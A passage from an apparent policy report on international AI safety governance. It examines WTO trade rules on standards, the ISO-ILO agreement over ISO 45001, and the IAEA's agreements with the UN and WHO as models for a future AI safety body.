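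| Is the standard relevant to the government's rule? | Depends on the standard and the rule | Depends on the standard and the rule |
| Would the standard achieve the objective at the chosen level of protection? | Depends on the standard and the objective | Depends on the standard and the objective |

ISO, the IEC and the ITU state in a joint brochure, World Standards Cooperation's *International Standards & trade agreements*, that they meet the Annex 1 definition and respect all six principles. They also say that policymakers who use their standards can be confident of meeting their WTO obligations. That goes too far, because the presumption in Article 2.5 can be rebutted and does not cover discrimination. ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee that oversees ISO and IEC work on AI, explains in *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* that the two bodies' drafting procedure is meant to safeguard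 the principles. This is evidence of good intentions, but a panel would look at how a particular standard was made.

Membership is the weak point because Annex 1, read literally, requires a body to be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, including Taiwan and Hong Kong. For diplomatic reasons, officials in Geneva rarely press the issue, but an exporting country with a lot of money at stake might.

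A panel would probably be reluctant to disqualify ISO or the IEC on this ground, because the TBT Agreement itself relies on them. Annex 1 takes many of its definitions from an ISO/IEC guide, and under Annex 3 national standards bodies send notices to the ISO/IEC Information Centre in Geneva. The ITU has no such place in the annexes, so it would have to rely more on its large membership and long practice.

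A new AI safety body could not rely on established practice. If it admits members by invitation, as the institutes' network does, it would have to make the invitation automatic or leave the final standard to another body. Whether WAICO could qualify depends on the accession rules in its charter. A new body's documents must also suit repeated use, so the method used to test a model could count as a standard, but a report that the model is dangerous would not.

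### How much of AI the agreement covers

These rules apply only to goods. Under Annex 1, services are "excluded from the coverage" of the TBT Agreement, and much AI is provided as a service.

The trade rules that apply to a language model depend on how it is supplied. If a carmaker builds the model into a dashboard, the car is a product, and rules about the dashboard assistant can be technical regulations. If a customer in another country uses the same model through a website, the trade is in services, which come under a different WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). If the customer downloads the model and runs it on a home computer, it is uncertain which rules apply, because WTO members have never settled whether downloaded software is a good, a service or something else.

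GATS has a weaker rule on standards, in Article VI:5. In service sectors that a government has agreed to open, a panel judging certain technical requirements must take account of international standards that the government applies. A footnote limits these to standards from organizations open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. An organization that passes the membership test for goods would therefore pass it for services too. Under GATS, a government has no general duty to use the standards, and it gets no presumption comparable to the one in Article 2.5 if it does.

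Some AI falls outside both sets of standards rules. The TBT Agreement does not apply to specifications that governments set for their own purchases, including purchases of AI for defense and public administration. It also has little bearing on a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, since nobody is trading it. Several of the risks that concern AI safety researchers arise during this internal use.

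Trade law can more easily cover how developers build a model. A technical regulation can cover production methods related to a product, and the tuna label concerned how crews caught the fish, which can't be detected in the canned product. The same reasoning might apply to a safety test required during the training of a model that will be sold in a device. The argument is weaker for standards on how a company should organize its management of AI, since they describe the company more than anything it sells.

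Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, writes that the unresolved questions include the coverage of AI under trade law, the lack of agreed terminology, and the difficulty of regulating a technology that adapts after its sale. She still sees potential in the WTO because it has binding rules and a dispute procedure, while most international texts on AI are voluntary principles or involve a limited group of countries. She found that by August 2024 the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI had published 31 AI standards and was working on 36 more, and the ITU had published over 100 by its own wider definition.

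Her argument about enforcement is weaker than it would have been in 2012. The Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can often leave the dispute unresolved by appealing. Some WTO members have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. Even if the Appellate Body were working, a government could allow unsafe AI products on its market without breaking the TBT Agreement, because that agreement, like the SPS Agreement, does not require countries to regulate.

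### AI at the WTO in 2025 and 2026

The WTO handles AI standards mostly in committee. Under Article 2.9, a government must notify other members of a draft technical regulation if the draft may significantly affect trade and either departs from international standards or has none to follow. The government must give notice while the draft can still be changed, allow time for written comments and take them into account. It can skip these steps if an urgent safety problem arises, but must notify other members immediately after adopting the rule. Because AI standards are still incomplete, most new rules for AI products that may significantly affect trade would require notification.

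The European Union notified its draft AI Act in 2021, and by 2024, according to Azevedo, various countries had notified measures on digital technologies, including AI. Other governments can then question a measure in the committee by raising a specific trade concern. Azevedo (2025) uses the AI Act as a case study of this procedure and examines how far it can reduce the fragmentation of AI rules. The procedure helps exporters learn about upcoming rules. However, the regulator only has to consider the objections, so two countries can exchange comments for years and still keep incompatible laws.

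In October 2025, WTO members discussed changes to their notification procedures and to the tracking of measures on ePing, an online alert service. At the same meeting, they prepared a session for 11 November on new international standards for AI and machine learning, semiconductors and GPS (WTO, *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade*, 2025). Another session that day was to cover metrology, the science of measurement. Metrology may matter more for AI safety, because a test method is of little use in trade if two laboratories get different results from the same model.

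The WTO Secretariat has concentrated on the economics of AI. Its *World Trade Report* for 2025 is devoted to the subject and includes simulations in which AI increases trade by more than a third by 2040. The Secretariat can inform members and organize sessions, but it cannot declare a standard international. That decision is left to panels, or to members acting together as they did in 2000.

Governments have also taken digital security disputes to the council that oversees trade in services. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, a report for the Third World Network, describes a meeting in June 2026 at which China severely criticized the European Union's revised Cybersecurity Act. China objected that the act, which is not specific to AI, would let the European Union identify countries as security concerns on the basis of "non-technical risks" in 18 sectors. A technical standard could not resolve this kind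 of complaint, because a supplier could meet every requirement and still be excluded for its country of origin. Governments may well restrict foreign AI models for the same reason, and an AI safety body's tests would then have little influence on the decision.

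## ISO's agreement with the International Labour Organization

Trade law can give an international standard legal weight, but it does not decide which of two organizations should write it. Under the WTO's principle of coherence, standards bodies are only expected to avoid contradicting one another. In 2013 ISO and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for working conditions, tried to ensure this for health and safety at work by agreeing that ILO standards would be the reference if their rules conflicted. ISO's committee still produced drafts that the ILO considered inconsistent with its standards, and the ILO could do little except object or withdraw.

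### Why both organizations claimed the subject

Governments founded the ILO in 1919. Each member country sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers, and each delegate votes independently. The conventions they adopt bind the countries that ratify them. Unions have no such vote at ISO, so a union that wants a say in a voluntary ISO standard usually has to persuade its country's standards body.

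ISO and the ILO clashed over management system standards for health and safety. Such a standard requires an employer to assign responsibility, look for hazards, train staff, check the results and correct mistakes, but it sets no limits on noise or dust. An outside auditor can then certify that the employer takes these steps, as auditors already did under ISO's standards for quality and environmental management.

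Participants at a 1996 workshop in Geneva decided that ISO should stop working on the subject and that the ILO was the more appropriate body, according to an ILO meeting report (2001). Representatives of governments, employers and workers then wrote ILO guidelines. An employer declares that it follows the guidelines, without needing a certificate.

Certification companies had meanwhile found a market for certifying workplace safety systems. A private group published a standard called OHSAS 18001 in 1999, after attempts to start one at ISO had failed, according to Eastern Research Group's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of Labor. Most of the group's thirteen listed members were certification companies or national standards bodies, and the commercial arm of the British Standards Institution (BSI) ran its secretariat. The group counted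 about 3,900 certificates worldwide in 2003 and more than 92,000 in 2011, although its counting method varied somewhat from year to year.

The ILO kept trying to hold ISO to the 1996 decision. In 2007 the ILO's Governing Body, its executive council of government, employer and worker representatives, asked ISO not to write a standard on the subject. ISO's own members also voted down an earlier proposal to declare ISO competent in the field, according to *ISO Health And Safety Grab Voted Down*, by the global union federation IndustriALL. BSI proposed a standard again in early 2013.

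### ISO's case for going ahead

The ILO objected to the new proposal in a letter of 26 February 2013. ISO sent the letter to its members with a reply from its Secretary-General, Rob Steele. The American trade magazine ISHN reprinted the reply in *International Labour Organization expresses concerns with an ISO occupational health and safety*. Steele defended ISO's right to consider the standard but took no position on whether it was a good idea.

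He denied that ISO would undermine governments, since only governments decide on regulations, including whether to refer to a voluntary standard in them. ISO had already written standards in heavily regulated fields such as food safety and medical devices, and in his view these had helped regulators. He argued that ISO did not need expertise in labor questions, since its national members could bring in the right experts. He also distinguished ISO's standards, which were for organizations, from ILO conventions, which were for states. Finally, he said that only ISO's members could decide whether to enter a new field, and that refusing to circulate a proposal because an outside organization disagreed would break ISO's procedures.

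Steele's legal position was strong. The "principle of speciality" limits the ILO to its mandate but does not give it exclusive rights over the subject, and the UN's division of labor among its agencies does not bind a private association like ISO.

His point about regulation is less convincing, because a voluntary standard can affect how people apply the law. In a resolution, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2016) feared that companies would present a certificate as evidence that they complied with the law. British unions expected some customers, especially in construction, to make certification a condition of winning contracts, according to the TUC's *Introducing the new ISO45001 safety standards*. A company that needs those contracts has little choice about adopting the standard.

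### What ISO promised in 2013

ISO launched the project in 2013 and signed its agreement with the ILO the same year. Under the passage the ETUC quotes, ISO standards on matters within the ILO's mandate "should respect and support" the ILO's standards and related action, partly by using ILO standards "as the source of reference with respect to ILO issues in case of conflict".

Public Services International (PSI), a global federation of public-sector unions, says the ILO was supposed to participate effectively in the drafting. ISO and the ILO set up their agreement as a pilot, so the ILO's Governing Body had to decide from time to time whether to continue it.

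The passage reads like a rule of priority, but it does not specify who decides whether a draft conflicts with an ILO standard, or what happens if the committee keeps the conflicting text. The word "should" may also be weaker than it looks, because in ISO's drafting rules it marks a recommendation, while "shall" marks a requirement.

In the passage, ISO agreed only to refer to the ILO's texts, whereas GATT Article XV:2 obliges one side to accept the other's findings. ISO's committee was therefore free to disagree with the ILO about what those texts required. The secretariats were also limited in what they could promise, because each national standards body has to satisfy its own members when it votes.

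### The dispute over the drafts

The ILO's comments on the draft of 2016, which the ETUC quotes, contain three objections:

- The draft did not make compliance with national law a minimum objective of the management system.
- It did not recognize safety committees and workers' safety delegates as ways for workers to take part.
- It did not properly distinguish consultation from participation. An employer who asks workers for their views has consulted them, but they may still have no part in the decision.

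In two of these objections, the ILO said the draft failed to "respect and support" ILO standards or principles. The agreement uses almost the same words, so the ILO was in effect complaining of a breach.

PSI had raised a related problem a year earlier. It thought the committee's definition of workers' representatives disregarded ILO Convention 135 (1971), which protects such representatives, because the draft did not ensure that workers could freely elect them. PSI also complained that the committee split into several task groups that met at the same time, so the ILO's small delegation could not follow them all, and that ISO's editors might then change the meaning of agreed text. PSI opposed the whole project, so its account is not neutral, but a small delegation would find it hard to cover parallel meetings in any large committee.

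Camille Gasnier's *L'OIT face au développement de normes volontaires* (2019), which draws on archives and interviews at both organizations, offers a less partisan explanation. It finds that the two had agreed on the aim of promoting the ILO's standards. As the work went on, the ILO ran into ISO's consensus rules and its principle that standards should not create technical barriers to trade. The dispute centered on workers' participation in managing health and safety.

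Good intentions were not enough, partly because ISO's committee had a reason to prefer looser wording than the ILO's. A government that dislikes an ILO convention's rule on elected safety delegates can decline to ratify it, but ISO wants companies everywhere to be able to use its standards, including those in countries where few workplaces have such delegates.

### How votes changed the text

In October 2014, a committee draft missed the required two-thirds majority, according to *Occupational Safety and Health Management Systems* (2014) by EUROGIP, a French organization that follows workplace safety policy in Europe. PSI reports that of 47 national bodies, 17 voted against the draft, 18 agreed with comments and 11 agreed without reservation. Unions had campaigned for a "no" vote.

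The ILO and ISO both sounded hopeful after a meeting in Geneva the following September. In ISO's *Workplace safety standard gets expert treatment* (2015), its acting Secretary-General called ISO's work an important complement to the ILO's standards. Sandra Polaski, a Deputy Director-General of the ILO, said a major reason for taking part was to make the resulting standard consistent with the ILO's own. ISO planned to publish the standard in October 2016.

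National bodies rejected the next draft in May 2016. ISO's rules require support from two-thirds of the committee's participating members and allow no more than a quarter of all votes to be negative. EUROGIP's *Negative vote on the ISO 45001 draft standard* (2016) reports that 28 percent of 58 bodies voted against the draft, including those of France, Germany and the United States. That is about sixteen bodies, roughly two more than the rules allowed. PSI (2016) welcomed the result and called for the ILO to write a standard itself.

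The committee's experts met in Canada in June to consider some 3,000 comments. According to EUROGIP's *What consequences of the negative vote on the ISO 45001 draft standard?* (2016), they discussed the ILO's objections and argued at length over the definition of a worker and the need to state explicitly that legal requirements come first. They decided to prepare a second draft for a vote. The final text passed in January 2018 with 62 votes in favor. Publication was set for 12 March 2018 (EUROGIP, *The ISO 45001 standard will be published on 12 March 2018*, 2018), about seventeen months behind ISO's 2015 schedule.

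The unions and the ILO did gain something from the drafting process. ETUC's *Trade Union Guide ISO 45001* (2018) says the text changed considerably, particularly on leadership and worker participation. The lost votes probably contributed more to those changes than the agreement did, because the committee had to revise the text once it could not pass. In April 2016, the ETUC had urged its member unions to join national committees and to comment and vote through them. But not every "no" vote supported the ILO's position. France, for example, wanted a simpler text that small businesses could use.

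### How the ILO judged the trial

The ILO's Governing Body extended the pilot for a year in 2014 and was due to consider it again on 27 March 2015. In PSI's view, the ILO could either stay and risk lending its name to a standard it could not accept, or leave on the ground that ISO was not keeping to the terms. PSI thought leaving would taint the standard but not stop ISO from finishing it.

The ILO evidently stayed for some time, since its officials attended the Geneva meeting six months later and it sent detailed comments on the 2016 draft. When the standard came out, ISO's magazine, ISOfocus, credited experts from 69 countries working in liaison with the ILO, the international union confederation and the international employers' organization.

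Later documents suggest that the special arrangement did not last. ISO lists eight liaisons with the ILO, on subjects such as cranes, noise and ships, but none with the committee responsible for ISO 45001. When the ILO opposed a new ISO project on social responsibility in 2020, it did not invoke the 2013 clause. This is reasonable evidence that the ILO had stopped relying on the agreement by 2020, but neither document shows whether the Governing Body terminated it or let it expire.

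### An earlier agreement that worked

The ILO had a better experience with ISO 26000, ISO's 2010 guidance on social responsibility. A 2005 memorandum gave the ILO a special status in the drafting. The *Statement of the International Labour Office on ISO/TS/P 289* (2020) says that the ILO contributed extensively to the text, which agreed fully with ILO standards, and encouraged national standards bodies to vote for it.

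The ILO attributed the credibility of ISO 26000 to its content, almost all of which came from instruments that representative bodies had already adopted. The committee was also unusual, because ISO asked each national body to appoint experts from six groups, including industry, labor and government. The ILO still called this a "half measure", because the national bodies kept control and some of them chose the groups' representatives themselves. There was also less to dispute in ISO 26000, because it gives guidance and is not meant for certification.

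When the French standards body proposed to revise ISO 26000 and add further standards through an ordinary committee, the ILO asked ISO's members and its Technical Management Board, which supervises the committees, to reject the proposal, but it could only make a recommendation.

### The usual ways into ISO

Most outside organizations take part through liaison. Category A is for organizations that contribute to most of a committee's work, and category B is for those that only want to stay informed. Category C is for organizations that contribute technically to a single working group, where experts prepare the text. The ILO has seven liaisons in category A and one in category B. As the ILO pointed out in 2020, no category of liaison gives an organization a vote in the committee or in the formal ballots on drafts.

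A partner agreement gives an outside organization a larger role by letting it write and publish standards jointly with ISO. CalConnect (2019), a non-profit consortium that writes standards for calendar software, published a final draft of its agreement with ISO. Under the agreement, each side sends two representatives to a coordination group. If both organizations approve a project, their experts write the text in a joint group, and each organization then puts it to a ballot. CalConnect can also offer its own finished standards to ISO for adoption.

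If either side votes against a joint project, each may continue alone. CalConnect can therefore keep its name off a text it dislikes, but ISO may still publish a standard on the subject. The terms are not quite equal, because CalConnect must work at least as fast as ISO, and a new vote at ISO can move a project forward again after a draft fails a ballot on either side.

The World Bank and ISO, by contrast, signed their *Memorandum of Understanding* (2016) to help developing countries build up their standards bodies and use international standards in trade, through training, workshops and joint research. They called it a statement of intent and did not commit to any specific project. The memorandum has no provision on what ISO's standards should contain, so the World Bank could not use it to object to a standard.

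### What an AI safety body could use

An AI safety body that met the conditions could use any of these routes, but none would let it stop ISO from adopting a rule weaker than the body's own.

| Route | What the AI safety body would need | Protection against a weaker rule |
|---|---|---|
| Liaison, category A | Enough staff to follow a whole committee | It can object at every stage but cannot vote |
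| Liaison, category B | An interest in the committee's work | It learns of the rule and can warn others |
| Liaison, category C | Technical experts for one working group | Its experts can argue for a stronger text as the group writes it |
| Partner agreement | Its own procedure for writing and approving standards | It can withdraw its name and publish its own text |
| Memorandum like the World Bank's | A shared interest in training or research | None |
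| Agreement like the ILO's | Adopted standards that ISO accepts as a reference | It can complain of a breach and then withdraw |

Category C would suit a network of testing institutes best, since their experts know how to evaluate models and could contribute while the draft is still easy to change. A partner agreement would give more control over a joint test method, but an institute that only publishes evaluations of particular models has no standard to offer. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has already published a management system standard for AI, so an AI safety body could face the same problem as the ILO, with customers taking a certificate as proof of safety.

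An agreement like the ILO's would probably protect an AI safety body less than it protected the ILO, although it looks like the most attractive option. The ILO could cite conventions that governments, employers and workers had adopted over decades. Without agreed limits on dangerous capabilities, an AI safety body would have little to cite under a clause on conflicts. A better clause would also name someone to decide whether a conflict exists and require ISO to delay publication, or at least to print the objection in the standard. Steele's reply suggests that ISO would resist giving an outsider a veto, but its members would still make all the decisions if it only had to print an objection.

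The national standards bodies offer more practical protection. A safety institute that sits on its country's committee can help decide that country's vote, and a little over a quarter of the votes is enough to stop a draft. The institutes would have to coordinate in perhaps fifteen or twenty countries, and AI companies might have more seats than the institute on some national committees. Blocking a draft also only gives time to improve it, as the second vote on ISO 45001 showed.

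The ILO also had the advantage that its own rules stayed in force whatever ISO published. In June 2022 it recognized a safe and healthy working environment as a fundamental right at work. *A fundamental principle and right at work*, by the safety professionals' body IOSH, says that every member state must now ensure such conditions, even if it has not ratified the two conventions concerned. An AI safety body that can only publish recommendations could not rely on such an obligation if companies and governments preferred a weaker ISO standard.

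## The International Atomic Energy Agency's ties to the UN and the World Health Organization

Critics of the agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the WHO think it gives the IAEA far too much influence over what the WHO does about radiation. The ILO, by contrast, complained that its agreement with ISO gave it too little influence over ISO's drafts.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology for energy, medicine and farming. It also writes safety standards and inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. People who propose an international agency for AI safety cite the IAEA as a model more often than any other organization, usually because of its inspections. A new agency would also need links to other organizations like the ones the IAEA has, which rest largely on agreements from the 1950s.

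### Two routes into the UN system

Most of the large UN agencies, including the WHO, the ILO and the ITU, are specialized agencies. Article 57 of the UN Charter reserves this status for organizations created by agreement between governments, with wide responsibilities in economic, social, cultural, educational, health or related fields. They make their agreements with the UN through the Economic and Social Council under Article 63.

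The IAEA took a second route, a relationship agreement with the UN outside Articles 57 and 63. Its founders presumably wanted it to report directly to the Security Council because that body, rather than the Economic and Social Council, deals with evidence of secret weapons programs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the International Criminal Court later took the same route.

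The UN's agreement with the WHO, which WHO reprints among its basic documents, and the one in IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959) differ on several points:

| Subject | WHO, a specialized agency | IAEA, with its own agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Regular reports to the UN | A report to each regular session of the General Assembly, and others to the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council when appropriate |
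| Security Council | Gives information and help on request | The same, and must also notify the Council when a question within its competence arises |
| UN recommendations | Puts them to its governing bodies and reports on the action taken | Considers UN resolutions and reports on the action taken if asked |
| Budget | The General Assembly may comment on any item | The General Assembly may comment on administrative aspects |
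| Agreements with other organizations | Informs the Economic and Social Council beforehand | Informs the UN beforehand |

The IAEA has somewhat more freedom over its money and a much closer connection to the Security Council. The first route would suit an AI safety body that did research and helped governments well enough. A body that checked whether states complied with limits on dangerous models would have reason to ask for the IAEA's terms. The institutes' network could not take either route as it stands, because it is informal.

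### What the 1957 agreement provides

Governments negotiated the agreement before the IAEA existed. The United Nations' *Draft Relationship Agreement* (1957) traces the talks to a General Assembly resolution of January 1957. A UN advisory committee then negotiated with the Preparatory Commission, the group of governments setting up the agency. The agreement took effect on 14 November, once the General Assembly and the IAEA's General Conference, made up of all its members, had approved it.

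The IAEA and the UN negotiated their agreement in about half the time the WTO and the IMF needed for theirs in the 1990s. The IAEA's negotiators had an easier task because its founding treaty, the Statute, already required the agreement to include reports to the UN and a duty to consider UN resolutions. Founders of an AI body could save time by putting similar requirements in its founding treaty.

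In the draft, the UN recognized the IAEA as "primarily responsible" for international work on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, but the word "primarily" caused difficulty. The two sides dropped it and agreed in an exchange of letters that the agency would have "the leading position in this field".

The agreement has three main parts:

- **Reports.** Besides its regular reports, the IAEA must tell the Security Council and the General Assembly when a country breaks its safeguards obligations, which are its promises not to divert nuclear material to military use. The Statute, in a copy on the site of the American laboratory PNNL, describes the Council as the organ with the main responsibility for peace and security.
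- **Information.** Each side promises the "fullest and promptest exchange" of appropriate documents, but neither has to hand over material that a member gave it in confidence. This exception does not apply when the Security Council asks for information under Article IX.
- **Attendance.** The UN Secretary-General may attend the IAEA's General Conference and its Board of Governors, a smaller council of member states, and speak without a vote. The IAEA's Director General has similar rights in the General Assembly's committees and the Economic and Social Council, but needs an invitation to address the Security Council.

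The duty to report breaches matters most in a crisis. In February 2006 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions that December. The IAEA could not have imposed sanctions itself, but its report carried weight because Iran had accepted inspections and specific limits by treaty. An AI agency with the same access to the Council would have little to report until governments had accepted obligations that somebody could check.

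### Safety standards with several sponsors

Radiation safety falls within the mandates of several organizations. The ILO covers workers such as reactor technicians, the WHO covers patients who have X-rays, and the FAO covers milk from contaminated farms. Article III.A.6 of the IAEA's Statute allows for this overlap. It authorizes the agency to establish safety standards but requires it to consult the UN organs and specialized agencies concerned and, where appropriate, work with them.

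The main product of these ties is the set of basic safety standards for radiation, whose current edition the IAEA published in 2014. Seven other organizations sponsored it and are named on the cover with the IAEA: the WHO, the ILO, the FAO, the UN Environment Programme, the European Commission, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and the Pan American Health Organization.

The basic standards start with work done outside the eight organizations that sponsor them. UNSCEAR, a UN scientific committee, reviews the evidence on how radiation affects people. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of specialists, draws up recommendations, which the IAEA describes as a key source for the standards. The sponsors then turn these recommendations into requirements. According to the IAEA, an inter-agency committee of 13 bodies has helped keep the organizations' guidance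 consistent for about thirty years.

Joint sponsorship helps the standards reach the right ministries. A hospital's X-ray department usually comes under a health ministry, which hears from the WHO far more often than from the IAEA. Joint sponsorship also helps when a country belongs to only one of the two bodies. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 (UN News, *US withdrawal from WHO 'risks global safety', agency says in detailed rebuttal*, 2026) but remains in the IAEA, so it still takes part in the standards through that body. North Korea left the IAEA in 1994 but stayed in the WHO.

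Joint sponsorship does not make a standard binding. According to a passage that GreenFacts reproduces from the jointly sponsored requirements for emergencies, states that belong to the other sponsors may adopt the requirements at their discretion, or as their membership obligations require. Unlike the Codex food standards, which are also a joint product of UN agencies, the radiation standards are not backed by a trade treaty.

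A sponsor that dislikes a draft can refuse to co-sponsor it, and readers would notice the WHO's absence from a standard on medical radiation. The ILO could not do this at ISO. But a sponsor may find it awkward to criticize a text after signing it. Baverstock and Williams (2006), in *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On*, object that the IAEA's mandate ties it to the Commission's recommendations, and argue that the WHO should be freer to express other views. Co-sponsoring the IAEA's standards probably makes it harder for the WHO to do so.

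### Planning together for emergencies

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 spread radioactive material over much of Europe. That September, the IAEA and other organizations set up the Inter-Agency Committee on Radiological and Nuclear Emergencies. The IAEA's *Inter-Agency Response to Radiological and Nuclear Emergencies* gives the history. The IAEA provides the committee's secretariat, and the committee maintains a joint plan, which it introduced in 2000.

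Eighteen organizations sponsored the IAEA's *Joint Radiation Emergency Management Plan of the International Organizations* (2017), including the WHO, the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's civil aviation and shipping agencies, and Interpol. The plan lists each organization's legal authority, responsibilities and capabilities, and includes standard operating procedures. According to PreventionWeb, it covers any "actual, potential or perceived" emergency, whether it results from an accident, a natural disaster, negligence or a security breach.

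The IAEA describes the plan as a "common understanding" of how each organization responds, which is weaker than an agreement that imposes duties. Firmer duties come from two conventions that governments adopted in 1986, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. The WHO, the FAO and the World Meteorological Organization are parties to both, so the treaties bind them too.

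In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The heads of the FAO, the IAEA and the WHO issued a joint statement on food safety, which the IAEA's *Working Together to Support Japan and Global Community* reprints. The WHO also assessed the health risks itself, partly to fulfill its role under the joint plan, according to slides published by the IAEA. An AI incident that disrupted hospitals, banks and air traffic would need the same kind of coordination, and the organizations concerned could plan for it without a new treaty. They would first have to agree on who runs the secretariat and which organization speaks to the public on each subject.

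### The 1959 agreement with the WHO

Article XVI of the IAEA's Statute also authorizes the Board of Governors, with the General Conference's approval, to make agreements with other organizations whose work is related to the IAEA's (text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974). The IAEA's *Relations with Specialized Agencies* (1958) records that the Board approved the text of an agreement with the WHO in September 1958. The World Health Assembly approved it in May 1959.

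Much of the agreement is routine. Each organization may attend the other's meetings without a vote, propose agenda items and ask for information. Three clauses have caused the controversy.

In Article I(2), the WHO recognizes that the IAEA has "the primary responsibility" for encouraging and coordinating research on atomic energy and its peaceful use. This phrase is close to the one that the IAEA had not obtained from the UN. But the same sentence preserves the WHO's right to concern itself with international health work, "including research, in all its aspects".

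If either organization plans a program or activity on a subject in which the other has or may have a substantial interest, Article I(3) of the IAEA-WHO agreement requires it to consult the other first, "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement". Under Article III(1), neither has to release information if doing so would break a confidence or interfere with the orderly conduct of its operations. Unlike the confidentiality clause in the IAEA's agreement with the UN, this one makes no exception for requests from the Security Council.

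The WHO has since signed looser agreements. Its 1989 agreement with the UN Industrial Development Organization requires regular consultation on matters of common interest, and its 1980 agreement with the International Fund for Agricultural Development requires each side to keep the other informed. Neither has a clause on adjusting planned work by mutual agreement.

### Whether the WHO is subordinate

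IndependentWHO, a coalition of campaign groups, began a vigil outside the WHO's headquarters in April 2007. According to the news agency IPS, the coalition says that the agreement makes the WHO "subservient" to the IAEA and prevents it from taking any action to achieve its health objectives. *Toxic link* (Tickell, 2009) called for the WHO to regain its freedom to give objective advice on radiation. The American anti-nuclear group NIRS (2000) had earlier argued that the IAEA should have no role in health studies after an accident, because its Statute gives it no such function and it promotes nuclear technology.

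The WHO denies all this. In a 2001 statement quoted by the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a German political foundation critical of nuclear power, it said that the agreement "does not in any way imply a submission of one organization" to the other. *Nuclear Threat Draws WHO and Civil Society Closer* (Capdevila, 2011) reports that Margaret Chan, the WHO's Director-General, met the campaigners in May 2011 and told them that the IAEA had no decisive influence on the WHO's actions. The WHO also agreed that industry should not influence research on radiation and health, and Chan promised to find out why the papers from a 2001 meeting remained unpublished (The Independent's *UN health agency upholds research on nuclear radiation*).

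On the text alone, the WHO has a stronger case than the critics who call it subordinate to the IAEA. Article I(3) requires each organization to consult the other with the aim of reaching agreement, but it does not require the WHO to abandon a study if the IAEA objects. The WHO can also ask for a revision and, if the two cannot agree on one, leave the agreement at the end of the year with six months' notice. In 2011 the campaigners wanted an amendment that would make the WHO the main coordinating body on radiation and health. Cuba was willing to second the proposal, but no government would introduce it, which suggests that the WHO's members were content to leave the agreement as it was.

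The IAEA's conduct after Chernobyl is harder to defend. According to Baverstock and Williams, the Soviet Union asked the WHO and the IAEA for help in 1989, and the IAEA organized an international assessment in which the WHO had only a minor role. In 1990 doctors told the visiting team about thyroid cancer in children exposed to fallout, but apparently nobody followed up on the cases. Senior IAEA officials remained hostile to such reports for several years, although by 1995 nearly every case of childhood thyroid cancer in parts of Belarus was due to the accident. The delay in accepting the link held up aid. Baverstock and Williams think the IAEA's mandate to promote nuclear technology, and its closeness to the industry, made the evidence unwelcome. They add that the WHO seems to accept the IAEA's dominance in investigating the health effects of accidents.

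Their own account also gives other explanations, none of them a result of the 1959 agreement. Many scientists at the time believed that radioactive iodine posed little cancer risk and that the cases had appeared too soon for the accident to have caused them. The WHO's headquarters and its European office coordinated badly. The WHO spent most of a $20 million program on unproductive pilot projects and on equipment and training. The United States and the WHO each claimed an exclusive agreement with the affected countries.

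According to the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, Keith Baverstock worked for the WHO from 1991 to 2003 and left after a dispute over publishing research, so he had inside knowledge and perhaps a grievance. In 1992, he, Williams and other scientists published a letter in *Nature* on thyroid cancer after Chernobyl. At least one WHO employee could therefore discuss the subject in public while the agreement was in force, though this doesn't show that the WHO supported him.

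After Fukushima, the WHO, UNSCEAR and the IAEA each assessed the health risks. A report on *the 5th International expert symposium in Fukushima on radiation and health* says that their dose estimates differed somewhat, but that they reached similar conclusions and expected no discernible health effects from radiation. Campaigners see these similar conclusions as further deference, but they could equally mean that the doses were low, as the report says. Three assessments are a better check than one, but a weaker check than they appear if all three rely on the same assumptions about low doses.

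The evidence fits a weaker version of the charge. The agreement helped establish a habit of leaving nuclear questions to the IAEA, and the WHO did not try hard enough to break that habit, even though the agreement did not forbid the WHO to act.

### Promoting and policing the same technology

The IAEA has an interest in the growth of nuclear power but must also warn people about its dangers. Even an honest official in that position may ask for stronger proof of harm than of benefit. Several governments have decided that one agency should not do both jobs. In 1974 the US Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and licensed reactors, and gave the licensing to a separate regulator. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty whose secretariat the IAEA provides, requires countries to keep their nuclear regulators effectively separate from bodies that promote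 nuclear energy. The IAEA itself combines the two functions, although it does not license reactors.

There was a political reason for combining promotion with safety. Many countries without nuclear technology wanted help acquiring it, and accepted inspections partly in return. An AI agency that offered only restrictions would probably attract few poorer members, and WAICO likewise combines promotional aims with safety ones. Separating the two roles does not remove every conflict of interest. Baverstock and Williams point out that a division of the US National Cancer Institute studied thyroid cancer after Chernobyl while also reassessing doses from American bomb tests in Nevada. The reassessment was complete by 1992 and showed that the earlier figures were much too low, but it was published only in 1997, after a leak to a newspaper.

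If a body with both functions makes an agreement with a health or labor agency, better wording can remove some of the risk:

- **Consultation.** The other organization gets a fixed time to comment, perhaps thirty days. Neither needs the other's consent to begin a study, continue it or publish the results.
- **Responsibility.** The organization that does not promote the technology has the primary responsibility for assessing harm to people. The 1959 agreement gave the IAEA a primary responsibility and the WHO only a reserved right.
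- **Confidentiality.** Either side may protect trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but not the existence or seriousness of a danger. A phrase as broad as "orderly conduct of its operations" should stay out.
- **Disagreement.** If the two issue a joint report, each may print a dissent in it.

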